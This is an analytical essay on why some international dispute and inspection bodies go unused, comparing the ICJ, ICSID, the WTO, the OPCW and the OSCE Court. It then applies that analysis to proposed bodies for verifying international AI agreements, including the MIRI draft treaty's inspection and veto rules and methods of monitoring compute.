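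Advance consent mattered more. In 111 of the 150 cases up to December 2019, one state brought the case based on consent that the other had given earlier, by treaty or by a general declaration. Much of that consent had previously gone unused. In recent decades, states have brought a series of cases under the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty in which Latin American states agreed to settle disputes peacefully. In 1989 the Soviet Union dropped its objections to the Court's jurisdiction under six human rights treaties. Legal scholars at the time expected this to matter little, but Georgia and later Ukraine sued Russia under one of the six, the treaty on racial discrimination.

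The change was probably political. In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule in Namibia, and many newly independent states lost faith in the Court. Its 1986 judgment for Nicaragua against the United States helped restore their confidence, and the end of the Cold War removed one reason for governments to avoid it. Each successful use of an old clause may also have shown other governments how they could use their own.

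The Court's recovery is small compared with ICSID's. Investors registered 63 new ICSID cases in 2025, one more than states filed at the Court in its first 45 years. The features Born describes may explain much of that difference, but the number of potential claimants probably explains more. Complaints at the World Trade Organization fell after its Appellate Body stopped working. That fall is better evidence for Born, because the same governments had the same kinds of dispute but could no longer count on a binding result.

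### The price of success

ICSID became controversial once it became busy. Critics object that investment treaties let foreign companies bring claims against the state in a way that local firms and citizens cannot. They also complain that hearings are often secret, that standards such as "fair and equitable treatment" are vague, and that there is no court of appeal to correct mistakes. Governments worry that companies will bring claims against ordinary regulation. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought arbitrations against Uruguay and Australia over their rules on cigarette packets. It lost both, but each government spent years defending a public health law.

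In 2025, investors from Western Europe and North America made up 58 percent of the claimants at ICSID, but states in those regions faced only nine of the new cases, or 14 percent. Five of the nine were against Mexico.

The outcomes of decided cases do not show that panels simply side with investors. Investors have won at least part of their claim in 49 percent of these cases and received no damages in 54 percent. When they did receive damages, they usually got half of what they had asked for or less. These figures can't settle whether panels are biased, because they depend on which claims investors bring and how much they inflate them. States also have to pay their lawyers even when they win.

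Bolivia gave notice in 2007 that it was leaving ICSID, followed by Ecuador in 2009, Venezuela in 2012 and Honduras in 2024. Leaving has not freed any of the four from arbitration. Investors may still be able to rely on older consents or on other arbitration rules, and in 2025 ICSID registered two new cases against Venezuela and one against Honduras.

Ecuador partly replaced ICSID with the PCA. Its model oil contracts of 2010 and 2011 provided for arbitration there, and Ecuador and Bolivia have both given the PCA's Secretary-General tasks under their arbitration laws. The move kept arbitration but changed who could review the awards. Only a committee that ICSID appoints can annul an ICSID award, on narrow grounds. For other awards, courts in the country where the arbitration has its legal seat can set them aside, and courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce them, also on limited grounds. A government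 that distrusts the World Bank may prefer review by national courts even if it loses as often. Ecuador rejoined ICSID in 2021, and despite the departures, membership rose from 147 in 2011 to 158 at the end of 2025.

States have withdrawn consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in a similar way. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was under way. Colombia gave notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá in November 2012, eight days after a judgment that awarded Nicaragua a large area of sea.

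Most states have kept their old commitments and avoided making new ones. Fontanelli finds that governments rarely write clauses giving the Court jurisdiction into new treaties, while applicants find increasingly inventive ways to fit their disputes into the old ones. A state that cannot sue over a war may sue over the part of it that touches a discrimination treaty, because a partial victory is better than none and the case puts its opponent under public scrutiny for years. Fontanelli suspects that these tactics discourage new clauses, but concedes that applicants may instead be stretching old clauses because they expect no new ones. A few recent treaties do send disputes to the Court, including a 2012 agreement between Austria and Albania on lending museum pieces. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, only urges its members to settle their disputes peacefully.

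## What separates used bodies from unused ones

Three explanations recur in the six cases: a strict jurisdiction trigger, a high sovereignty cost and a good alternative forum. The cases compare as follows, with separate rows for the WTO before and after its Appellate Body stopped working:

| Procedure | Who can start it | Can the accused stop it? | Who bears the cost of asking | Main alternative | Does the result bind? | Record |
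|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Commission, formal inquiry | A state with a declaration, or a warring party | Yes, unless both sides have made declarations | The requesting state | United Nations inquiries | No | None since 1991 |
| Challenge inspection | Any member | No | The requesting state | Private talks, special missions | No | None since 1997 |
| OSCE Court, conciliation | Any of 34 members | No | The applicant, but the Court pays the conciliators | International Court of Justice | No | None since 1995 |
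| Space claims commission | Either state, after a year of talks | No | Both states | A negotiated payment | Only if both agree | None since 1972 |
| WTO, 1995–2019 | Any member | No | The complaining government | Talks, or tariffs for a large economy | Yes | 593 complaints, 24 a year |
| WTO, 2020–2025 | Any member | It can appeal into the void | The complaining government | Talks, or tariffs for a large economy | Only without such an appeal | 51 complaints, 8.5 a year |
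| Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1899–1970 | Both states together | Yes | Both states | Panels of their own, a standing court | Yes | About 25 arbitrations |
| ICSID, claims under investment treaties | A foreign investor | No | The investor | The host state's courts | Yes, and national courts enforce it | About 630 cases by 2025 |

None of the four unused procedures guarantees a binding result. But the early Permanent Court of Arbitration did, and it had very little work, so a binding result is not enough to attract cases.

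Six chosen cases cannot prove what causes disuse. Three factors, each present or absent, give eight possible combinations, which is more than the number of cases. The sample is also not random, since it would miss any body that fell idle without anyone writing about it. Comparing pairs of similar procedures is more informative, especially when they share the same states, staff or treaty.

### When the accused state can refuse

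International bodies seem to be used less when the accused state can veto a case. Vermeer and Akande counted 150 cases at the International Court of Justice, and 111 of them relied on consent given in advance. The two states jointly brought another 18, and 10 depended on the other state's acceptance. The remaining 11 followed up earlier judgments. Excluding those 11, 80 percent of the cases relied on advance consent.

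Before 2000, 14 of the 71 cases based on advance consent relied on a general treaty for settling disputes, such as the Pact of Bogotá. Since then, 16 of 40 such cases have.

Accused governments lost their veto in trade disputes when the WTO replaced GATT, and regained much of it in December 2019. *Legalized Dispute Resolution* (Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter, 2000) reports an average of 4.4 cases a year under GATT and 30.5 in the WTO's first years. After 2019, complaints fell by about two thirds. Other causes contributed to both changes, but the two together are harder to explain without the veto.

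Governments often used GATT's dispute procedure despite the veto, probably because members that expected to bring their own complaints later had some reason not to block every case.

A dependable way to start a case also does not bring in cases by itself. Russia and Ukraine never used their power to force a fact-finding inquiry on each other, and challenge inspections, the space claims commission and OSCE conciliation are unused even though the accused cannot veto any of them. ICSID requires the same written consent for conciliation as for arbitration, yet it registers very few conciliations. This is partly because many investment treaties offer only arbitration, but the negotiators of those treaties evidently found a binding award more useful too.

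### What it costs to accuse

The OPCW regularly conducts routine inspections, but its power to conduct challenge inspections goes unused, even though both apply to the same states. A challenge inspection requires a government to make an accusation, while OPCW staff schedule routine inspections as part of their job. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether challenge inspections go unused because of the political consequences of an accusation or simply because a government has to act first.

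The Fact-Finding Commission's two missions were requested by the OSCE and Poland, neither of which had troops whose conduct a mission could expose. Governments at war turned down or ignored the Commission's offers. This suggests that having to ask for a mission is less of an obstacle than what the mission might expose, though two missions are limited evidence.

A state can face pressure from a more powerful one even after winning its case. Keohane and colleagues describe how the United States pressed Mexico to drop a GATT case about an American law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing, although Mexico had already won before the panel. In 1990, according to press reports, the American government told Nicaragua that future aid depended on abandoning a claim for more than $2 billion, which rested on Nicaragua's 1986 victory at the International Court of Justice. Small states that depend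 on a larger one for trade or aid may therefore see little point in bringing a case.

Sovereignty cost also helps explain why the United States attacked the Appellate Body. The alternatives open to the United States mattered too, since other members that lost important cases still want the Appellate Body back.

The OSCE Court is the best evidence against this explanation, because no member has asked for its cheap, confidential conciliation, even for a dispute as harmless as a fishing boundary.

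States also accept a good deal of intrusion when they want an agreement badly enough. In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the introduction to a book on treaty design, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports that 63 percent of disarmament agreements in a random sample give an international organization a formal role in monitoring, compared with fewer than a quarter of other security agreements. A government that gives up a weapon needs to know that its rivals have too, so it has a reason to admit inspectors. These figures cover only what treaties provide for, and states can agree to a power and then leave it unused, as they have with the challenge inspection.

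### Where else a state can go

Alternatives best explain why a body goes unused when they are familiar and easy to use. Romania and Timor-Leste each had a sea boundary dispute with a larger neighbour, but only Romania could get a binding judgment. Romania went to the International Court of Justice, while Timor-Leste used a conciliation procedure that no state had tried before.

*Why Adjudicate?*, a book by the political scientist Christina Davis reviewed in Elsig (2012), makes a similar comparison in trade, looking at how Peru and Vietnam dealt with rules on labelling fish. Peru belonged to the WTO and used its dispute procedure to change the European Union's rules. Vietnam had not yet joined, so it negotiated with the United States and failed. The two countries faced different opponents, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an alternative to direct negotiation may help a country with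 little bargaining power.

Governments may prefer an alternative to an international body even when the alternative works poorly. The United States government's annual survey of foreign trade barriers listed 126 in Japan between 1995 and 2004. Washington took six of them to the WTO and raised most of the others in talks. The survey still listed 41 of them after more than two years of talks, with no progress reported. The United States knew how to bring a case, since it was the WTO's most frequent complainant, but talks were easier to continue and avoided a public quarrel with an ally.

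Some states agree in advance to settle disputes through talks. *The Political Logic of Dispute Settlement* (Davis 2015) summarises a study by Ásgeirsdóttir and Steinwand of 186 maritime boundary agreements, 56 of which specify bilateral negotiation for later disputes, even though the Law of the Sea Convention would otherwise offer courts and arbitration. Poor states and pairs of states with very unequal economies were the most likely to choose negotiation. Poor states may fear the legal bills, or the richer neighbour may insist on a setting where its size gives it an advantage.

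This explanation is hard to disprove, because every unused body has an alternative if doing nothing counts as one. A fair test would require naming the alternative in advance and explaining why a particular state should prefer it. The explanation passes that test for Romania's choice but not for Liechtenstein's neglect of the OSCE Court, because Liechtenstein had no obvious better route after 2005.

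### Which treaties include a dispute procedure

The six cases start after states had created a body. *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (Koremenos, 2007) examines the earlier decision about whether to provide for disputes. In a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, about half had some provision for resolving disputes. These provisions were more common in treaties that addressed difficult problems, such as a strong temptation to cheat, uncertainty, or a promise that a government might later regret.

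The sample comes from the United Nations Treaty Series. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes a version with 145 treaties, 71 of them economic. At least two trained readers coded each treaty independently, answering more than 500 questions about its design. A separate group judged what problem each treaty addressed, so that the treaty's design would not influence the judgment. The group still had to infer the problem from the treaty's goals and background research, which leaves room for error.

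Guzman's lower figure, 20 of 100 treaties, is compatible with this because he counted only mandatory clauses, while Koremenos counted any provision, including a promise to hold friendly negotiations.

Koremenos's data support the claim that states put more dispute procedures in treaties that deal with harder problems, but they do not show that states use those procedures. Human rights treaties are about twice as likely as environmental ones to have a dispute provision, yet governments have rarely brought human rights cases against each other. The data therefore do not fully support Koremenos's broader conclusion that international law is "quite efficient" because states do not create dispute procedures they are unlikely to need.

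### Who brings the cases

The European Convention on Human Rights is a good test of private access because both states and individuals could complain under it. By 2000, states had made fewer than fifteen complaints and individuals had made thousands, according to Keohane and colleagues. There are far more people than states, but governments could have complained on behalf of people mistreated abroad, and most of the few state complaints concerned people with ties to the complaining country.

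Keohane and colleagues rate courts on three features. Independence is how far judges can decide without government control, and access is how easily parties other than states can bring a case. Embeddedness is how far a judgment can take effect without further action by the losing government. They expect easier access to bring more cases, and give these averages for the years from each body's founding to about 2000:

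| Body | Access | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent Court of Arbitration | Low | 0.3 |
| International Court of Justice | Medium | 1.7 |
| GATT | Medium | 4.4 |
| WTO | Medium | 30.5 |
| European human rights system, before its reform | High | 23.9 |
| European Community's Court of Justice | High | 100.1 |

The pattern broadly supports their argument, though they caution against inferring causation from it. The three features they rated also don't fully explain how many cases a body hears. The WTO and the International Court of Justice have the same scores on all three, yet the WTO heard about 18 times as many cases a year. It also heard more than the human rights system, which was easier to access.

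Whether a body gets used probably depends on who wants the case brought. An industry that loses sales to a foreign trade barrier can calculate its loss, hire lawyers and lobby its government, and in the United States such firms often help prepare the complaint. The people affected by a border dispute are usually scattered and unorganized. Where companies can sue directly, they don't need to lobby their government. When Germany kept out a French liqueur, a German importer sued, so France did not have to take Germany to court. The importer's 1979 case established that European countries should generally accept each other's product standards.

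Private parties cannot start proceedings at either the Fact-Finding Commission or the space claims commission, so Doctors Without Borders and the satellite company Iridium depended on governments that had other interests to protect.

Governments still differ in how readily they sue. Davis argues that filing a complaint lets a president or prime minister show voters and industries that the government is defending them. Leaders who face strong legislatures would therefore sue more often than leaders with a free hand, who would prefer quiet talks. According to Elsig, the statistical analysis of GATT and WTO cases from 1975 to 2004 supports this, and in the United States an industry's political contributions made a complaint more likely. Elsig also notes that the argument fits the American system best, that the tests do not clearly separate the GATT and WTO periods, and that the data end before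 later changes such as China's growing role.

Trade ties also matter outside trade law. In *Protecting Trade by Legalizing Political Disputes*, Davis and Morse (2018) studied filings at the International Court of Justice by more than 190 countries between 1960 and 2013. They compared pairs of countries likely to have disputes, mainly neighbours and pairs that included a great power, matching those with a similar propensity to trade. A country was more likely to sue a state that accounted for a larger share of its trade. Davis and Morse argue that a lawsuit keeps a quarrel from spreading to the rest of the relationship.

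This counts against Decaux's explanation of why the OSCE Court is idle, which is that friendly governments settle by negotiation and a court can't help hostile ones. Countries with a valuable relationship do go to court, and many of the OSCE Court's members trade heavily with each other, but they mostly chose another court.

### Staff and the first case

An organization's staff can find work for it. Gray's study of economic organizations found that those able to attract talented staff and set policy with some independence were more likely to be alive. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that 10 percent of major organizations had died since 1815, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. They counted an organization as major if it had a large membership, strong institutions or a substantial staff. They also cite earlier work that found organizations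 with more than 50 staff to be more robust. Officials can expand their own mandates too, they write, as when United Nations officials helped make peacekeeping a core task although the Charter does not mention it.

Busy organizations also hire more people, so a large staff may be a result of use as well as a cause. The cases suggest that both happen. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's office expanded its work only after other treaties had created the demand. The OSCE Court has had no such demand, and its one part-time employee has had little capacity to look for it.

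Capable staff can also make a procedure less necessary, as the OPCW's special missions to Syria did for challenge inspections.

An unused body also has difficulty attracting its first user. Keohane and colleagues point out that a court without cases cannot build a reputation or a group of supporters. Davis and Morse cite researchers who argue that states choose a forum partly based on their past experience with it, but no state has experience with an unused one.

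The first user also faces delay and uncertainty that later users avoid. In the earlier numerical example, a state gained 5 more from using a body than from its best alternative. If the delay and uncertainty of going first amount to a loss of 6, no state will go first, even though the second user would gain the full 5 and the two together would come out 4 ahead. A fund that paid the first applicant's expenses could close a small gap like this one. It would not have helped at the OSCE Court if members expected little from conciliation anyway.

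### Whether use is the right measure

A defender of an idle body can argue that the number of cases is the wrong measure, since a court that kept every state to its promises would have none. Davis (2015) lists deterring violations as a function of dispute settlement. Heavy use can be a bad sign, as in 2018, when new tariffs led to more WTO complaints.

The objection is right about raw counts, but few researchers have worked out how many disputes could have become cases. Davis and Morse did this for territorial disputes and found that 18 of the 82 between 1960 and 2000, or 22 percent, led to a filing at the International Court of Justice. The court received only about two cases a year in that period, which makes it look neglected, but by this measure states used it fairly often. Nobody has published a comparable rate for most of the unused bodies.

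A body's work can also continue after the body is closed. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) examined 26 major organizations that states had terminated. Other institutions took over all the functions and assets of nine, and some of the functions and assets of another twelve. Similarly, when a body sits idle, governments may have given up on the problem or dealt with it elsewhere.

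A claim that a body deters breaches needs evidence. One test is to compare members with similar non-members, before and after the members accept the body's authority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaches fall over a decade from 10 to 6 among members and from 10 to 7 among non-members. The body can plausibly be credited with preventing only 1 breach, because non-members' breaches fell by 3 without it. Even that may be too much credit, because states that intend to comply are more likely to join.

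Diplomatic records could provide more direct evidence, as they could for Canada's claim over Cosmos 954. For an inspectorate, the best evidence would be an internal memo advising against a violation because inspectors might come.

Elsig reports Davis's finding that filing a trade complaint at the WTO significantly shortened disputes between the United States and its trading partners. The true effect was probably larger, because political pressure had sent the harder disputes to the WTO, and harder disputes should last longer. The finding does not apply to an unused body, because the governments in these disputes had seen the WTO rule many times.

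Losing a body can also show what it prevented. If WTO members that joined the interim appeal arrangement now break trade rules less often against each other than against members that didn't join, the prospect of a binding appeal is one likely reason. The comparison would have to account for the fact that those who joined may have been more law-abiding already.

None of this evidence exists for the OSCE Court, and challenge inspections have little of it.

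### Questions to ask about a proposed body

1. Who can start the procedure, and can the accused state stop it at any later stage, such as appointing the panel, hearing an appeal, paying the staff or publishing the result?
2. What would the party that asks have to reveal or risk, and could an official, a group of states or a private victim ask instead?
3. In three or four real disputes from the past, what did the parties do, and why would they have preferred the new body?
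4. What happens after a finding if the losing state ignores it?
5. Which powerful member is likely to lose most often, and what could it do to disable the body?
6. Does the body have routine work that keeps its staff busy and makes its visits or hearings ordinary?
7. Who is likely to bring the first case, and who would pay for it?
8. How many disputes or suspected breaches of this kind occur each year, and who will count them?
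9. If the body has no cases after ten years, what evidence would show that it had deterred violations?

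## Proposed bodies to verify AI agreements

Governments and researchers have proposed an international body that would check whether states keep agreements to limit or test their most advanced AI systems. No such body existed in early December 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California, has drafted a treaty that would create one. The draft allows challenge inspections, but the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Most of the other checks would take place routinely.

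### What a verifier would check

An AI model's abilities come largely from training, a long calculation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. Training the most advanced models, known as frontier models, uses thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, often for months. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of basic arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Running a trained model to answer questions or do work is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chips.

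An agreement might cap the size of training runs, require safety tests before a company releases a model, or limit who may own large numbers of chips. A verifier would need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. To check a safety test, it would also need to confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

### The calls of 2026

In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set AI standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The President of the Republic of Finland published the call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), listing 20 countries, and the Dutch government published it a day later listing 21. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not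 signed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

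A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the text of the announcement, doesn't mention an inspection agency, and the checks it describes apply to companies rather than states. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

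Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British effort needs the United States and China to take part. In September, technology executives convened by President Donald Trump signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Without the two countries that do most frontier AI development, a new body would have the same weakness as the OSCE Court, which the states with the region's most dangerous disputes never joined.

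### How a challenge inspection would work

Unlike the 2026 calls, the MIRI draft specifies who could start an inspection. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until it can proceed safely. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025, and would monitor those above 10^22. This goes much further than anything governments are discussing, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. But a milder agreement could use the same kinds of checks.

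The draft creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body of experts led by a Director-General. Under Article X, a challenge inspection works as follows:

1. A member state requests an inspection, or the technical body's own analysis points to a suspicious site.
2. The Council asks for more information, proposes an inspection or drops the matter. An inspection needs the Council's consensus.
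3. The host state must give access within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. The inspectors must be people whom both the inspected state and the requesting state have approved.
5. The inspectors pass on to the Council only what bears on the agreement.

Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year, and only a consensus of the Council can change that number.

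Suppose American satellites find a new building in western China that draws about as much power as 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. China has declared no data centre there, and the United States requests an inspection. The Council's two members, the United States and China, must both agree, so China can block the inspection by voting no. The United States could likewise block an inspection of a building in Nevada, because neither Article III, which sets the Council's voting rules, nor Article X stops a member from voting on its own case. Either country could also block an inspection in an allied country.

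Inspectors would have little time even if both agree. The draft estimates that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours, so the inspectors might arrive as a banned run was ending.

### The chemical weapons model

Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They quote the Convention's rule that any member may request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but leave out the negative voting rule that makes this right effective. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, was closer to the Convention. It gave five of the Council's 15 seats to the permanent members of the Security Council and filled the rest by election.

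| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 15 | 2 at first |
| Vote on an inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 vote to stop it | Needs 8 votes in favour | Needs both members |
| Can the accused state vote? | No | Yes, if it has a seat | Yes, if it has a seat |
| Can the United States or China alone block an inspection of itself? | No | No | Yes |
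| Longest wait for access | 120 hours after notice | 24 hours after the call | 24 hours after the call |
| Yearly limit per country | None | 20 | 20 |

Under the earlier draft, China would have needed at least seven other members to withhold their votes, but under the later one it needs no other member's help. In the inequality given earlier, q (the chance that the trigger works) falls to roughly zero whenever one of the two powers is accused and objects.

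In other ways the newer procedure is stronger than the chemical one. Inspectors get access much sooner and may search people leaving on foot, whom the Convention exempts. The draft also prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a declared facility. Inspectors who found 10,000 undeclared chips would therefore not have to prove what the chips had been used for, whereas they would have had to prove this for chlorine in a Syrian laboratory.

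A request can be useful even if it is vetoed, because the refusal can be evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the building hides a breach, and that China would refuse 90 percent of inspections if it had something to hide and 20 percent if it did not. After a refusal, Washington should be about 82 percent sure of a breach, because 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82. However, if a government refuses every request on principle, its refusals are not evidence of a breach. The draft makes such a policy lawful, whereas under the Convention, refusing to admit inspectors is itself a breach.

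The limit of 20 inspections a year suggests a possible fix in which each power gets its own quota. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty initially let the United States and the Soviet Union each inspect the other's missile sites 20 times a year without a vote. Those inspections covered listed sites, so a similar quota for suspected sites would be a bigger concession. But it would let each power inspect the other without a formal accusation, and neither could block the other's inspections. As written, the limit mainly protects countries that have no seat on the Council.

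### What would run without a request

Most of the draft's verification does not depend on anyone's suspicion:

| Measure | What starts it | What either power can block |
|---|---|---|
| Register of all large chip clusters | Automatic, within 120 days and then every 90 days | Nothing |
| Tracking of new chips from factory to data centre | Production of the chips | The technical body's monitoring rules |
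| Continuous on-site monitoring of declared clusters | Automatic | The choice of monitoring methods |
| Approval of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The host state's report | The training run itself |
| Interviews with researchers | The technical body's programme | The programme |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A person who comes forward | Nothing |
| Challenge inspection | A request or the technical body's analysis | The inspection |

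The on-site monitoring can include inspectors, cameras, power meters and devices on the chips themselves. The technical body can also rerun some of a data centre's declared work to see whether it gets the same result. As with the OPCW's routine inspections, a government admits these inspectors because the agreement requires it of everyone, and nobody has to accuse it first.

The veto over training runs supports verification. A run above 10^22 FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. If Washington refused an inspection, Beijing could hold up American training runs until Washington allowed it. This leverage would be limited because the draft already bans the largest runs, and a secret run could go ahead without approval.

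Once a run has started, the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, but either power can veto the body's decisions. The Council also needs consensus to appoint the Director-General and adopt the budget, and Article III has no fallback if members disagree. A similar gap let the United States stop the WTO's Appellate Body. The routine checks are much easier to start than a challenge inspection, but one of the two powers could still disable the body that coordinates them.

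Routine monitoring also covers only declared chips. To close this gap, the draft would track new chips from the factory onward and require states to find existing ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Challenge inspections would matter most for these smaller clusters, provided someone had reason to suspect a particular site.

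### Which checks are ready

The most complete survey of methods here is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND. It divides the task into checking that declared computing was what its owner claimed, and checking that there was no undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state that defeats one may still be caught by another:

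| Layer | What it does | How it starts | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chip does | Routine | Unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | Routine | Needs research and new devices |
| Sensors | Measure power use and similar signals to estimate total computing | Routine | Needs research and trusted computers |
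| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | A person comes forward | Ready, but effect unclear |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Routine or on suspicion | Ready, but effect unclear |
| National intelligence | Collects information by each state's own means | Each state decides | In use, but effect unclear |

The layers of verification that would run constantly, without anyone having to make an accusation, are the least ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly concludes that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, but that the great majority of the other methods need years of research first. Physical access can often make up for missing technology, so an early agreement would be more intrusive than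 a later one.

One method under discussion is compute accounting. A data centre logs its work, inspectors check a sample by running it again, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left over for a violation. The accounts would have to be very accurate. Using the draft's figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A data centre with 10,000 of them has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so an unexplained 1 percent would be enough for three banned runs.

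Software can also try to recognise training from signs such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work. If a data centre runs 1,000 jobs a month and 20 are training runs that inspectors are looking for, software that correctly classifies 95 percent of those runs and 95 percent of the other jobs will flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 harmless jobs. Nearly three in four alarms will be false. An inspector already on site can settle a false alarm by asking the operator for records, but if each alarm led to a challenge inspection, the accusing government would be wrong most of the time.

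### Secrets

Sovereignty costs would be high even for states that complied with the agreement. Before a monitored training run, the host state must show the technical body all the training code and data. The draft limits the exposure with supervised access and logs, and bars inspectors from removing storage devices. But an inspector who has read the code can remember a useful technique, and such techniques are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

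The technical body must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A French or South Korean company would therefore reveal its plans to the governments of its strongest foreign competitors, even though its own government would have no vote on the Council. Under the earlier draft, the agency would have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation.

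Military and intelligence data centres are a harder problem because Scher and colleagues expect that their owners may want no monitoring. The draft therefore allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This resembles managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has a similar drawback. A government that wanted to train a banned model in secret would have good reason to do it in a military building, where checks would be lightest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might also resent the exception.

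Commercial data centres hold customers' information too, including medical and banking records. Some checks reveal little of it. Chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but much less when answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to verify the cabling but would not need to see any code.

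The choice of inspector also affects what states risk by agreeing to inspections. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, argues that a verifier with its own frontier companies might go easy on them or use inspections to learn rivals' methods. It proposes that countries without such companies, like Australia, help build the verification system, though it concedes that Beijing would not see Australia as fully neutral because of its alliance with the United States. The MIRI draft instead gives the most access to the two countries with the most to gain from seeing each other's work.

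The commentary's model is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which Australia took to the UN General Assembly after the consensus rule let a single state block the negotiations. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and have detected North Korea's nuclear tests, but no state can yet request an on-site inspection. This is another case where routine monitoring works but the power to inspect on request goes unused, though here the cause is the missing ratifications.

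### Washington's and Beijing's own verification

Under Article X, the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, using their own intelligence services. Members may not interfere with each other's remote surveillance, including satellites, or deliberately hide things from it.

Having the two governments check each other could help the technical body, which would have no spies or satellites and would depend on states for leads about hidden sites. It would also make the agreement easier to sign, because neither government would have to trust an international official's word on a matter of national survival. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow worked in much this way, without an independent inspectorate.

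It could also replace the body. Both powers would receive all its data and could draw their own conclusions, so they would have little reason to request a challenge inspection that the other could refuse. The alternative, A in the inequality, would be strong for the two states whose requests mattered most. Countries without large intelligence services would depend on what those two chose to tell them.

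Article XII gives states an even stronger alternative. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies it must first try measures such as sanctions, but it does not have to request an inspection, so a powerful state could bomb a suspected site without requesting one, as in Syria in 2018. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus and so could hardly censure one of its own members.

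An unused power to demand challenge inspections might do little harm if routine data and national intelligence were good enough. But governments might accept gaps elsewhere, such as lighter checks on military sites, because they expected to be able to demand an inspection if they became suspicious.

### Whether two powers would accept anything stronger

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council on the grounds that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly as the technology develops. They also expect powerful states to join only if the terms suit their security interests, which is the best defence of the veto. If neither Washington nor Beijing would let outsiders order an inspection of its military sites, the only possible agreement is one with a veto. The veto over WTO appointments may have been necessary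 for the same reason.

But both countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, accepting inspections of any site, including military ones, with no vote on their own cases. The concession is limited, since the American law that implements the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Still, both have signed a treaty without a formal veto. Scher and colleagues also compare their Council with the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that Board has 35 members and settles most questions by majority vote.

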